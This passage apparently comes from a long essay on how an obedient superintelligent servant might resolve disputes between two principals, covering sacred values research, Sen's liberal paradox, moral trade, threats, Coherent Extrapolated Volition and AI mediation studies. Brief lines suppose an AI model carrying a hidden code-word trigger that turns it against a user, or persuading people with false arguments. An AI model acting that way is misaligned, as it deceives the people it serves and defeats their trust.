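The simplest thing the servant could offer is new land. It could drain a marsh, water a desert or build an island, giving room to anyone who wanted it for crops or houses. A substitute can even settle a dispute over a holy place if only one side considers it holy. If Alice holds a hill sacred because of the graves on it and Bob only wants its building stone, the servant could give Bob a quarry elsewhere and leave the hill undisturbed.

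Religions have long used copies of holy places, which Hassner calls mirror sites. A synagogue recalls the Temple, a church recalls the Holy Sepulchre in Jerusalem, and labyrinths have let believers who couldn't travel act out a pilgrimage. Such copies serve well for ordinary worship, but believers still rank the original higher. A superintelligence could make a copy that no instrument could tell apart from the original, but a pilgrim could still object that the sacred events happened elsewhere.

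People care about originals from an early age. In *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates*, Hood and Bloom (2008) showed children a machine that seemed to copy any object. The children were three to six years old, and the machine was a conjuror's cabinet, according to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*. Children were less willing to accept an identical replacement for an attachment object, such as a blanket they slept with, than for a favourite toy. In a second study, children often valued something that had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II more than an identical copy, but they did not prefer the original of another kind of valuable object.

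So even small children don't treat everything as irreplaceable. Most of what Alice and Bob own is probably more like the toy than the blanket, and copies would end many quarrels over it. The studies don't measure how much anyone would give up to keep an original, which is what matters in a dispute.

In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?* (2012), the same researchers later pretended to duplicate a live hamster. Most children thought the second hamster had the first one's broken tooth, but about half doubted that it had the same memories. When the first hamster had a name, about 70% doubted it, according to Scientific American. Perhaps people who have named a hill and told stories about it are also harder to satisfy with a copy, though a study of children's beliefs about hamsters is weak evidence for this.

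Something can count as the original even when its materials are new. At Ise, the home of Japan's sun goddess, priests rebuild the main shrine in new timber every 20 years on a neighbouring plot, and worshippers accept the new building as the real shrine. A servant's copy could gain the same standing, but only if the religious authorities agreed, however well it was made.

The servant could also copy a painting atom for atom, shuffle the two, destroy every record of which was the original, and give Alice and Bob one each. Each would have an even chance of owning the original, and neither could ever find out who had it. This might satisfy them if each mainly hates the thought of the other having it. It wouldn't work for a hill, because everyone could identify the original by its location.

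### Taking turns

Claimants can take turns if they want access to the original and don't mind others having it at other times. Two towns, for example, can display a painting in alternate years. In Hebron, Jews and Muslims worship in separate parts of the shrine that both associate with Abraham, and each community has the whole building to itself on about ten days a year. Soldiers enforce this arrangement, which followed a 1994 massacre in which a Jewish settler shot dead 29 Muslim worshippers. Hassner regards forced divisions like this as unstable and unsatisfactory to everyone.

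A superintelligence could easily schedule access to a shared holy site, but some days matter more than others. The Islamic calendar moves about 11 days earlier each solar year, so Ramadan sometimes overlaps with Passover, as it did in 2022 and 2023. If Muslims and Jews want the same site on the same evening, a schedule that works for the rest of the year may not prevent conflict.

Sharing a place can also make it hard to change. *Governing the Sacred* (Perez, 2024) compares five ways to govern contested holy sites, including preserving the existing arrangement. Several churches share the Holy Sepulchre in this way, and RUSI's *Governing the Sacred* shows the arrangement's best-known symbol, a ladder that stays on a ledge because nobody has the right to move it. A servant that needed consent from both Alice and Bob for every change could likewise be unable to make even minor ones.

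### Compensation and sacred values

Compensation works when the claimant would accept some payment for giving up the claim. People in a richer valley can pay more, but as with the statue, Bob may want more as he gets richer. Some people say no payment would be enough, and offering them one can make matters worse.

The main evidence comes from *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007), which surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises they were asked about, but some, whom the paper calls moral absolutists, rejected any trade, however much it would benefit their people. Moral absolutists made up 46% of the settlers on giving up land, 54% of the students on Jerusalem and the refugees'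 right of return, and more than 80% of the refugees on the right of return.

Each participant judged a hypothetical two-state peace deal, of which there were six versions. A random third saw only the painful compromise, another third saw it with a material benefit added, and the rest saw it with a symbolic concession from the other side.

| Group | Compromise | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
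|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for wrongs |
| Students | Give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel gives up its sacred claim to the West Bank |
| Settlers | Give up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up the right of return |
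| Settlers | Recognise the right of return as legitimate, without admitting refugees | Peace and prosperity | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to the land |
| Refugees | Give up the right of return | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up its sacred claim to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel and settle only in Palestine | Peace and prosperity | Israel symbolically recognises the right of return |

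The material benefit reduced anger and support for violent opposition among people who weren't absolutists, as an economist would expect, but increased both among absolutists. The pattern held for settlers and students, and absolutist refugees reacted as the other absolutists did.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. The odds of intense anger and disgust fell by about half among students, the odds of intense support for violence fell by three quarters among settlers, and the odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack fell by about half among refugees. If 30% of a group would otherwise have been intensely angry, halving the odds would lower that to about 18%. The concessions didn't make people more confident that a deal would succeed, so they seem to have mattered for their own sake.

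The billion dollars a year came to only about $140 for each Israeli, and a superintelligence could offer thousands of times more. But the promise of peace and prosperity, which is worth far more than $140, also backfired. Each experiment compared one benefit with none, so the results don't show whether an enormous offer would win absolutists over or enrage them further. Participants were also responding to imaginary deals, and people might behave differently when facing a real one.

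Scott Atran, one of the researchers, reports similar backfire effects in later studies that also covered Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians (Library of Social Science, 2018). According to *Sacred Conflicts* (The Dish, 2012), the effect also appears for issues that weren't originally religious, such as Iran's right to nuclear capability. These results come from the same research group, so they broaden the original finding more than they test it independently.

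If the finding holds for principals, a servant that opened every negotiation with a generous payment would sometimes start a fight. If Alice wants the dam for her grandfather's sake, she might take an offer of money as an insult, but soften if Bob admitted that his own grandfather had been wrong to stop it. The servant could suggest and even draft the apology, but Bob would have to make it himself.

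## Conflicts over how other people should live

Alice and Bob could avoid many quarrels by each running half of the valley, as long as neither cared what happened in the other half. But suppose Alice thinks fishing is cruel. A border down the middle of the river would keep hooks out of her half, but the salmon in Bob's half would still suffer. Her objection is an external preference, because it concerns how other people live, and no border can satisfy it.

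Wealth can make the problem worse. If Bob's town catches 1,000 salmon a year and the servant makes the valley a thousand times richer, the town might catch a million. Alice will be richer too, but that doesn't reduce the catch.

Some people ask for less. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote Forethought's essay on convergence, describes someone who would call the future great if their own part of it suited them and the rest contained nothing they found morally repugnant. Such a person could accept a border and a short list of bans. If Alice's list contains only torture, Bob can probably agree to it without giving up anything he wants. If it contains fishing and Bob wants to fish, they still disagree about what he may do on his side of the border.

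### Two readers and one book

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen showed how external preferences can set personal freedom against mutual benefit. He began with the complaint that majority voting is illiberal. You should be free to choose whether you sleep on your back or your belly, even if most of your neighbours have strong views about it.

Sen's example has two possible readers and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that British prosecutors had tried to suppress as obscene. Later writers call the readers Prude and Lewd. If Alice is Prude and Bob is Lewd, Alice would prefer that nobody read the book, but she would rather read it herself than let Bob read it. Bob would enjoy reading it, but he would enjoy it even more if Alice had to. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes a summary in which Lewd wants to corrupt more than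 he wants to be corrupted.

| Outcome | Alice's ranking | Bob's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads the book | 1st | 3rd |
| Alice reads it | 2nd | 1st |
| Bob reads it | 3rd | 2nd |

Suppose the servant lets Alice and Bob each decide whether to read the book. Alice declines it and Bob takes it. But both would rather Alice read it than Bob, so the servant could please them both by giving it to her instead. Alice would then object that her reading is her own business and she would rather nobody read it. If the servant takes the book away from her, Bob can ask for it again. An article at Econlib describes this cycle, in which nobody reading beats Alice reading, Alice reading beats Bob reading, and Bob reading beats nobody reading.

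Sen proved that this problem is general. No method of choosing for a group can guarantee a choice that meets all of these conditions:

- The method works whatever preferences people have.
- At least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of outcomes, such as whether they themselves read a book.
- If everyone prefers one outcome to another, the group doesn't end up with the other.

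Printing more copies wouldn't help, because Alice objects to Bob reading the book. The theorem also applies to any permanent protections they might give their private lives. If a servant has standing orders to leave each principal's private choices alone and to make every Pareto improvement it can find, it will sometimes be unable to obey both.

The conflict in this example arises only because Alice and Bob each care about what the other reads. If Bob cared only about his own reading, he would not care whether Alice read the book, and the two would no longer agree that she should.

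### Rights that people can give up

The philosopher Allan Gibbard replied to Sen that people should be able to waive their rights. Alice has a right not to read the book, but she knows that if she uses it, Bob will use his right to read. She would rather read the book herself, so she waives her right and does. Both prefer this to Bob reading it, and nobody has forced her. The servant might still have to check that she reads it, and it isn't clear that a valley where a superintelligence monitors people's reading is a liberal one.

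People can also gain by bluffing when rights can be waived. *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* (Karni, 1976) showed this with Gibbard's story about a marriage. Angelina wants to marry Edwin, but would rather stay single than marry the judge, who is willing to marry her. Edwin would like them both to stay single, but would rather marry Angelina than see her marry the judge. If everyone is honest, Edwin uses his right to stay single and nobody marries. If Angelina convinces Edwin that she would otherwise marry the judge, he has a reason to waive that right and marry her.

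Now suppose Angelina pretends that she would marry the judge rather than stay single. Edwin believes her, waives his right and marries her, so her lie gets her what she most wanted. Edwin could bluff in return by claiming he would rather she married the judge than him. She must then either admit the truth or end up with the judge. Karni points out that the outcome depends on the players' personalities, what they know and how they negotiate. A servant that could tell what Angelina really wanted could expose her bluff, but she might not want it to.

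### Ignoring preferences about other people

Another reply is to leave some preferences out of the count. *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights* (Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2003) describes Sen's own solution, which relies on people being liberal. A liberal person asks others to count only those of his preferences that fit with other people's choices about their own private lives. A liberal Bob might still hope that Alice reads the book, but he wouldn't want the servant to act on that hope. The servant would then have no unanimous wish to follow, and Bob would read the book himself.

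The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a broader case in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He separated personal preferences, about what people enjoy or use themselves, from external ones, about what other people should have. In a town choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre, 40 people might want to swim, 50 might want to see plays, and 20 might use neither but admire athletes. The theatre wins by 50 to 40 if the town counts only personal preferences, but the pool wins by 60 to 50 if it also counts the admirers. Dworkin considered this a kind of double counting, because the swimmers get extra weight from other people's approval of them. Counting prejudice has the opposite effect, giving a despised group less than its share because others think little of it.

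H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, objected that nobody's preference counts twice here. The 20 admirers are separate people with one vote each. His arithmetic seems right, but Dworkin could still say that how much a person gets shouldn't depend on how much others admire them.

If the servant followed Dworkin, it would ignore what Alice thinks of Bob's reading, and he could have the book. It might also ignore her objection to fishing, but she could answer that she is objecting for the salmon's sake. If a fish's suffering matters in itself, the servant should count it whatever Alice prefers. So before the servant can discount external preferences, someone has to decide whose interests count directly, and Alice and Bob may disagree about that. The servant could settle whose order to follow by discounting Alice's objection to fishing, but that wouldn't satisfy her.

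People also disagree about which matters are private. Gotoh and colleagues contrast the colour of a person's shirt with smoking in a shared space, where the smoker claims a right to smoke and the non-smoker claims a right to clean air. They quote the economist M. J. Farrell, who expected the question of how much to leave to individuals to remain a major political issue.

Robert Nozick and others treated a right as control over one's own actions instead of ranking outcomes. Gotoh and colleagues note that variants of Sen's problem survive this change. When Alice and Bob each control only their own reading, Bob reads the book, although both would prefer that Alice read it. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has since proved that the conflict can also survive when people describe the same events in different ways. Some had hoped that allowing for these differences would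 soften it.

### When an invention ends the quarrel

With a good enough air filter, smoking would affect other people almost as little as the colour of a shirt does. Similarly, bioengineered meat could satisfy both diners who want the taste and texture of meat and people who want to end animal suffering. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people might one day alter their taste buds to prefer plants, or live as digital minds and eat virtual steaks, though altering taste buds would change what diners want instead of supplying it.

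Whether an invention can end the quarrel over salmon depends on what Alice objects to and what Bob enjoys.

| | Bob wants the taste of salmon | Bob wants to catch and eat a wild salmon |
|---|---|---|
| Alice wants no fish to suffer | Grow salmon flesh without growing a fish | Alter wild salmon so that they feel no pain, if both accept this |
| Alice thinks it wrong to eat any fish | Make a plant that tastes like salmon | Nothing serves both |

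A more capable servant can provide better versions of the three things that might work, but it can't fill the last cell. If Alice objected to the practice itself so strongly that even enjoying imitation flesh seemed degrading to her, the plant would fail too. The servant could find out by asking her whether she would still object if no fish had to die.

It is hard to judge how often people object in this deeper way, because today they rarely have to say whether they do. Someone who opposes factory farming can cite the suffering without deciding what they would think of meat grown in a vat. If good substitutes ended the suffering, it would become clear how many objections remained.

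### Trading one moral concern for another

Even where no invention helps, two people who disapprove of each other may be able to make a deal. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as any trade that differences in the parties' moral views make possible. In its main example, Victoria is a vegetarian for the animals' sake, and her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but he enjoys many vegetarian dishes. Victoria cares about poverty and gives about $100 a year. They agree that Paul will give up meat and Victoria will give 1% of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the deal makes the world better.

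Direct opponents can trade too. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. The two donations would largely cancel out, so they send the whole $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both like. Ord shows that this can work even if each thinks their own side's campaign is twice as effective as the other's. Rebecca would then expect the two campaign donations together to help her cause as much as $500 spent unopposed. She should still agree to the deal if she would rather give $2,000 to Oxfam than $500 to her unopposed campaign.

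Suppose that Bob's town fishes, which Alice thinks is cruel, and Alice's town holds a Sunday market, which Bob thinks is sinful. Each principal values their own town's habit at 3 and the other town's at −5. If both towns carry on, each principal gets 3 − 5 = −2. If both stop, each gets 0, so each gains 2 if they swap promises to stop. But if each valued their own town's habit at 8, carrying on would give them 3 each and they wouldn't swap. A plain swap suits principals who dislike the other town's habit more than they like their own town's. The swap also isn't a joint option if each principal has ordered the servant to protect their own town's habit.

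Ord thinks lack of trust is the main practical obstacle. Victoria has to trust that Paul isn't secretly eating meat, and that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. A contract can help with the first worry but not the second, since even Paul may not know what he would have done. A superintelligence could help with both. It could check what people do and predict, much better than they can, what they would have done without the deal.

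Trade can also tempt people to behave badly. Someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat might eat more of it in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Ord accepts that this could cancel much of the benefit of trade, but argues that it wouldn't leave things worse overall, because people would stop making such offers if they clearly did more harm than good. That seems too optimistic when each person decides separately, because Alice may gain by paying one angler to stop even if her payment encourages ten more people to start fishing and others have to deal with the new anglers.

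Moral trade has a short history outside philosophy. Before the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections, thousands of people used websites to offer to swap votes with people in other states, so that a vote for Al Gore, for example, would go where it might change the result. In 2012, a site called Repledge planned to match donations to the Republicans against donations to the Democrats and send the money to charity. It closed before making any trades, presumably because of unresolved legal questions. Pelc (2025) argues in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* that vegetarians and evangelists, or opponents in the abortion debate, could turn zero-sum games into positive-sum ones by structuring their deals correctly.

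In the survey experiments on sacred values, offers of money angered moral absolutists, so it matters what each side offers. Ord thinks that a special currency that people could spend only on moral services might ease the discomfort of trading sacred things for ordinary ones. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it fits the experiments. Alice might accept a day without fishing in exchange for a day without markets and still be insulted by an offer of cash.

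Some disputes may not allow even a moral trade. *The Problem (and the Value) of Radical Moral Disagreement* (Lyreskog, Wilkinson and Atuire, 2025) describes disagreements that persist even under ideal conditions for resolving them, and that provoke emotions too intense for compromise. These features are among those that distinguish radical disagreements from ordinary ones, and they don't show how common radical disagreements are. If they are common among principals, a servant that brokers moral trades perfectly will still find many people unwilling to trade.

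### Dividing the galaxies

In Forethought's deal, a majority with common-sense ideas about a good life gets the Milky Way, and a smaller group of total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, gets every other reachable galaxy. The Milky Way contains roughly 10¹¹ stars, so if humanity can reach at least 10¹⁸, the utilitarians give up at most one ten-millionth of the stars, and the majority has a whole galaxy in which to build its utopia. In a shorter account of the essay, co-author Will MacAskill describes a version in which environmentalists keep the Earth and utilitarians spread to distant galaxies.

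The deal works because the majority wants only one galaxy and the utilitarians don't mind which ones they get. It also requires the groups to tolerate each other's plans. If the majority thinks that filling galaxies with blissful digital minds is an abomination, it will object even if those galaxies are millions of light years away, just as Alice objected to fishing on Bob's side of the river.

Forethought expects superintelligence to make such deals easier by enforcing them and by supplying countless AI delegates to search for bargains at almost no cost. A minority who cared about the welfare of digital beings could then pay everyone else to treat them well, if that was cheap. But a majority might ban what a minority values most. MacAskill compares this to current laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs. Someone who thinks pleasure is the only thing worth having might say that these laws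 forbid some of the best things a person can buy.

Forethought also warns that trade is less likely to produce a good future if only a few people have power, since fewer views will be held by anyone with something to trade. If 1% of people hold a view, the chance that at least one of two randomly chosen principals holds it is about 2%, compared with about 99% for 500 principals. Alice and Bob may reach a deal more easily than 500 principals would, but that is partly because they can ignore what nearly everyone else thinks.

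The division also depends on one side having wants that limited resources can fully satisfy, since two groups that value each additional galaxy as much as the last would gain little from trade. MacAskill still considers partial agreement combined with trade the most likely route to a nearly ideal future. But his best guess is that the future, if humanity survives, will achieve only 5–10% of its potential value. This figure is a judgement, and it compares the future with the best possible one, so such a future could still be far better than the present.

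### Opponents who nearly agree

In Forethought's example, worshippers of different gods may have less to trade with each other than with an environmentalist. Suppose the valley has ten hilltops and ten marshes. Alice wants temples to her god, so she values each hilltop at 9 and each marsh at 1. Bob wants temples to a different god and values the sites as Alice does. Claudia, an environmentalist, values each marsh at 9 and each hilltop at 1. If Alice shares the valley with Claudia, she can take the hilltops and Claudia the marshes, and each gets 90. If Alice shares it with Bob, their payoffs add up to 100 however they divide it, so an equal deal gives them 50 each.

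This assumes that Alice sees no value in Bob's temples. If each thought a temple to the other's god was 60% as good as one to their own, an equal division would give each of them 50 + 0.6 × 50 = 80. At 90%, each would get 95, which is more than Alice got with Claudia. So slight differences cause large losses only when people see almost no value in a future that falls just short of their ideal, as they would if the best futures were as narrow a target as Forethought assumes.

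Rivals with similar beliefs can also offend each other more. Alice might tolerate Claudia's indifference to temples but regard Bob's temples as blasphemy. His temples would then have negative value for her, so even dividing the hilltops equally would leave her with less than 50.

### How greater capability can push people apart

Rival views agree on health and wealth now, but Forethought expects them to diverge once people can pursue each ideal to its limit. It compares this to two people who walk away from the same spot. They must still be close together after 10 metres, but if their directions differ by only 10 degrees, they will be about 17 miles apart after 100 miles.

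Suppose Alice thinks a good life consists of pleasure and Bob thinks it consists of satisfied desires. The servant spends its first 10 units of effort on health, and Alice and Bob both value each of these units at 1. They divide the remaining effort equally between their two ideals, and each values a unit spent on their own ideal at 1. The table shows the total value each gets, depending on how much they mind a unit spent on the other's ideal.

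| Total effort | They don't mind | Each unit costs them 0.5 | Each unit costs them 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 units | 55 | 32.5 | 1 |
| 1,000 units | 505 | 257.5 | −89 |

With 10 units, they agree about everything. Growth to 1,000 makes both much better off if they don't mind each other's projects, though each gets only about half of what sole command would give. If each unit of the other's project harms them more than a unit of their own benefits them, growth makes both worse off, and they would prefer to leave the last 990 units unspent and keep 10 each. Although their disagreement is severe, they could still make a deal in which both hold back.

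People now also have practical reasons to agree with each other. Forethought notes that people with very unusual moral views risk disapproval and may find it harder to trade or cooperate. For example, polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church, but in 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, the church's president announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. If a servant met all of Alice's needs, she would depend less on her neighbours and have less reason to share their views, or to pretend that she did.

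Even people who accept the same moral theory could want different futures. Two utilitarians who agree that only pleasure matters may disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently. This disagreement matters little while both are trying to cure malaria, but it matters a great deal when they are deciding what to build in a billion galaxies. Moorhouse gives another example, in which some people want the future to stay recognisably human and others hope that very different successors will take over. Both groups want to prevent an AI catastrophe, but they may disagree profoundly about what should come next. Moorhouse thinks a compromise may be possible.

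Recent history offers some evidence against divergence. The World Values Survey, which covers many countries, has found that societies tend to shift towards secular values and self-expression as they industrialise and grow richer. Forethought doubts that this will continue, because the trend may have depended on which countries happened to grow powerful, or on economies that needed human labour. These are fair reasons not to extrapolate, but they don't show that the trend will reverse. The case for divergence rests on what people could do with a superintelligence, but many people may never want to pursue any ideal to its limit.

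### Threats to do what someone else abhors

People who care about what others do are also vulnerable to threats. Suppose Bob cares nothing for animals and tells Alice that he will have thousands of them mistreated unless she gives him her share of the quarry's income. If she pays, he spends the money on things she doesn't value. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Forethought gives a similar example and points out that, whichever choice the threatened person makes, they are likely to think the world is worse than if the person threatening them had never existed.

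Even a few such threats could cancel the gains from many trades, because harm can take few resources to produce. Suppose that, by Alice's standards, one unit of resources spent on cruelty does as much harm as 100 units spent well do good. If people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats and the rest well, the harm outweighs the good by 100 to 99. Some moral views give harms this much weight. On others, some harms are easier to cause than the goods that would make up for them.

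Threats can also do harm when nobody carries them out. Forethought suggests that people with the best values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples. It also says that it hasn't studied threats in depth and that little public research exists, partly because writing about threats might encourage them. Its warning is therefore about how bad the damage could be, not how often threats would occur.

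Someone who is good at making threats has a reason to oppose a ban on them, even if a ban seems to be in everyone's interest. Suppose that without a ban Bob expects to gain 13 and Alice expects to lose 17. The difference of 4 is the total loss expected from threats that go wrong. A ban would prevent that loss, but Bob will accept it only if Alice pays him at least 13. She would be buying protection from the person who threatens her, and others might learn to make threats in the hope of a similar payment.

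The parties would also have to agree on what counts as a threat. Suppose Bob tells Alice, "I'll go on fishing unless you pay me." He is offering a moral trade if he would have fished anyway, but making a threat if he took up fishing only to upset her. A superintelligence might be able to tell the difference, but Bob could prepare by developing a real enthusiasm for fishing years before the negotiation.

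Joint command of the servant can prevent some threats. If the servant acts only on orders that both principals accept, Bob can't use it to mistreat animals. But he can still refuse to approve the animal hospital that Alice badly wants until she gives him something for it. A ban on this would have to include rules for when a principal may withhold consent, and Alice may want to keep that power.

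## Changing what the principals believe and want

So far we have taken the principals' beliefs and wants as fixed, but a superintelligence could also end a conflict by changing them. If Bob came to care about animals, for example, he would approve Alice's hospital without asking for anything in return. The superintelligence could show him that the hospital would keep disease out of his own herd, or help him think through why he pampers his dog and ignores every other animal. It could also persuade him with whatever arguments worked, true or false, or give him a simulated valley in which he had won every dispute with Alice. Bob might stop objecting in all four cases, but he wouldn't get what he wanted in every one.

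### Correcting factual mistakes

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies how advanced AI might change society, made the case for trustworthy AI advisers in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. He imagined computer scientists on the political left and right each training an AI to predict events accurately, then examining its inner workings to find out what it treats as true. Shulman expects the AIs to give the same answers, much as scientists of different religions agree about plate tectonics. A voter who couldn't follow the details would still see that rival parties had reached the same result.

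Shulman thinks this would help most when the evidence is strong but not conclusive. If something is 70% likely, the people it suits may act as if it were certain, while their opponents act as if it were impossible. An adviser that both sides trusted could persuade them that the probability is 70%.

Whether this would settle a quarrel depends on what else divides the two sides. Suppose Alice would accept a dam that killed up to 30% of the salmon, and Bob one that killed up to 10%. Alice expects the dam to kill 5%, and Bob expects 60%. The servant works out the true figure.

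| Salmon the dam would kill | Alice's view of the dam | Bob's view of the dam |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | For | For |
| 20% | For | Against |
| 60% | Against | Against |

If either of them was right, they now agree. If the dam would kill 20% of the salmon, they still disagree, but they now know that they disagree about how much the salmon matter. Learning the facts can also create a disagreement. If both had expected the dam to kill 5%, they would have agreed to build it until the servant told them that the figure was 20%.

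Forethought suggests that much apparent moral disagreement is about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Shulman gives the historical example of people who wanted to bar women from a profession and argued that women didn't want to enter it. If that had been true, the bar would have been unnecessary.

Bob also has to believe what the servant tells him, and he may suspect that Alice has ordered it to distort the figures. Shulman thinks this problem is fairly easy to solve once the technology is mature, because each side can train its own adviser and compare the answers. It is harder early on, when a country with a lead in AI may refuse to hand over its best model because the model gives it bargaining power. Even if it handed the model over, its rival would struggle to rule out a hidden trigger, such as a code word that turns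 the model against it. Alice and Bob could each keep a small separate adviser, trained by people they trust, to check the servant's claims.

Some people may prefer not to learn the facts. Shulman worries that they will declare their religion or politics true by faith and ask an AI to protect that belief by managing what they read and whom they talk to. AI would also make it easy to produce thorough and appealing propaganda for views that almost no expert would defend. Shulman's best guess is still that people will end up much better informed and will largely agree on the facts. But a servant that carries out any order it can would help Bob avoid the facts if he told it to.

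### What people would want if they thought for longer

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an AI should go beyond correcting facts and work out what people would want under better conditions. The essay begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would carry out his request but wouldn't get him the diamond. He would have asked for box B if he had known.

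Yudkowsky then applies the same idea to deeper wants. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the person they wish to be, and had grown up further with other people. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others. His real motive is hatred, though he believes hatred never justifies killing. If Fred hated Steve less, he would be horrified at the thought of killing him, so Yudkowsky wouldn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition. Alice's wish for the dam might not count either if it came from a family grudge she would like to be rid of, but it probably would if she were proud of the grudge.

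The AI acts where people's extrapolated wishes agree. This isn't a majority vote, because a strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled preference of 60%. Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about. If people's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should shut down safely or ask its programmers for help rather than guess. Yudkowsky meant all this as a starting point that could be replaced if people's extrapolated wishes favored something else.

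The proposal was meant for the whole of humanity, but two principals could use it too. If Alice and Bob would both oppose the dam after long reflection, the servant doesn't build it. If they would still disagree, the servant has no shared wish to carry out, and their conflict remains. How much conflict this method could end depends on how much reflection would lead people to agree.

Forethought doubts that reflection would bring the principals' views close enough together. With superintelligent help, each person could run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years. But people would have to choose how to reflect. They might resolve contradictions in their views differently, give different weight to simple theories and gut feelings, or differ in how far they would move from their present values. If there is no objective moral truth, Forethought sees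 little reason why these choices should lead everyone to the same conclusions.

Suppose a plan for the future depends on 20 separate moral questions, and after reflection Alice and Bob have a 90% chance of agreeing on each. They have a 12% chance of agreeing on all 20, but a 68% chance of agreeing on at least 18. Forethought's worry about small errors matters less for principals who can accept a couple of differences.

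Even if there is a moral truth and people discover it, they may not act on it. In Forethought's example, you might suspect that after countless years of reflection you would no longer think your partner mattered more than a stranger, and still buy your partner a birthday present. The servant could try to explain the reasoning that would change your mind, but Forethought compares this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. People may also choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do, and ask them only how to put it into practice.

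Reflection could also replace what somebody wants instead of clarifying it. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a large random pattern in a mathematical game could die out. If the servant educated the hunter-gatherer until he had the scientist's interests, it might satisfy him by answering the scientist's question, but he would never have become chief.

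Yudkowsky warns people against overriding a friend, Fred, because of what they think he would want. If Fred has heard their argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky thinks they should accept his decision. He makes an exception for a genie powerful enough to grant a disastrous wish. He thinks it would not be kind to give Fred a genie that still obeyed him after he told it to stop explaining the danger. The servant is more like the genie than a human friend, but we have assumed that it obeys.

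### An AI that drafts common ground

Researchers have tested whether an AI mediator can bring people closer to agreement in an hour, though nobody can yet test what people would want after a million years of reflection. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Groups in the UK, usually of five people, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used the predicted rankings in a simulated election to pick the best drafts. The members then ranked these drafts, criticised the winner, and received revised versions.

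Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups. Each mediator could earn a generous bonus for writing the statement the group liked best. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators had some training but weren't professionals, and in this comparison neither they nor the machine could revise a statement after criticism.

The discussions also changed some people's minds. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of an issue, so a group split four to one scored 60 points. The score rose by about eight points on average, which is roughly what we would see if one person in 25 switched to the majority. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

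In 75 other groups, people read and rated one another's statements without a mediator, and agreement stayed the same. Something about the mediated statements therefore seems to have helped, though the mediator may not need to be an AI, since views converged by a similar amount in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement.

The majority grew more often than the minority, in 29–32% of rounds compared with 20–26%, which could mean that a mediator like this simply pushes everyone towards the majority. But minority views had a weight of 36% in the revised statements, although minorities made up only 29% of the groups on average. In a separate citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, but views on Brexit didn't change. The method seems to work best where people haven't already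 taken a side.

A person can also endorse a group statement without agreeing with all of it. Tessler and colleagues point out that people may endorse a statement because it fairly describes what they still disagree about. If Alice and Bob both sign a statement that says "we value the river for different reasons", the servant still doesn't know whether to build the dam.

Later work mostly concerns how to use such systems more widely. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain that ranking statements leaves less room for exaggeration than asking people how strongly they feel. They hope AI can let very large groups deliberate while treating everyone equally, but say this needs further technical and practical work. People would still have to read and write as the discussion developed. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a way to avoid this by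 having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. Alice's and Bob's representatives might then reach an agreement while Alice and Bob felt exactly as before.

People may also refuse to take part. In an experiment that *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reviews, people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would help run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. Habermas's name may also not suit the machine. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites a critic, Volpe, who argues that Habermas never said people should deliberate in order to reach consensus. A system that searches for agreement might therefore get in the way of people reasoning for themselves.

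### How well AI persuades people

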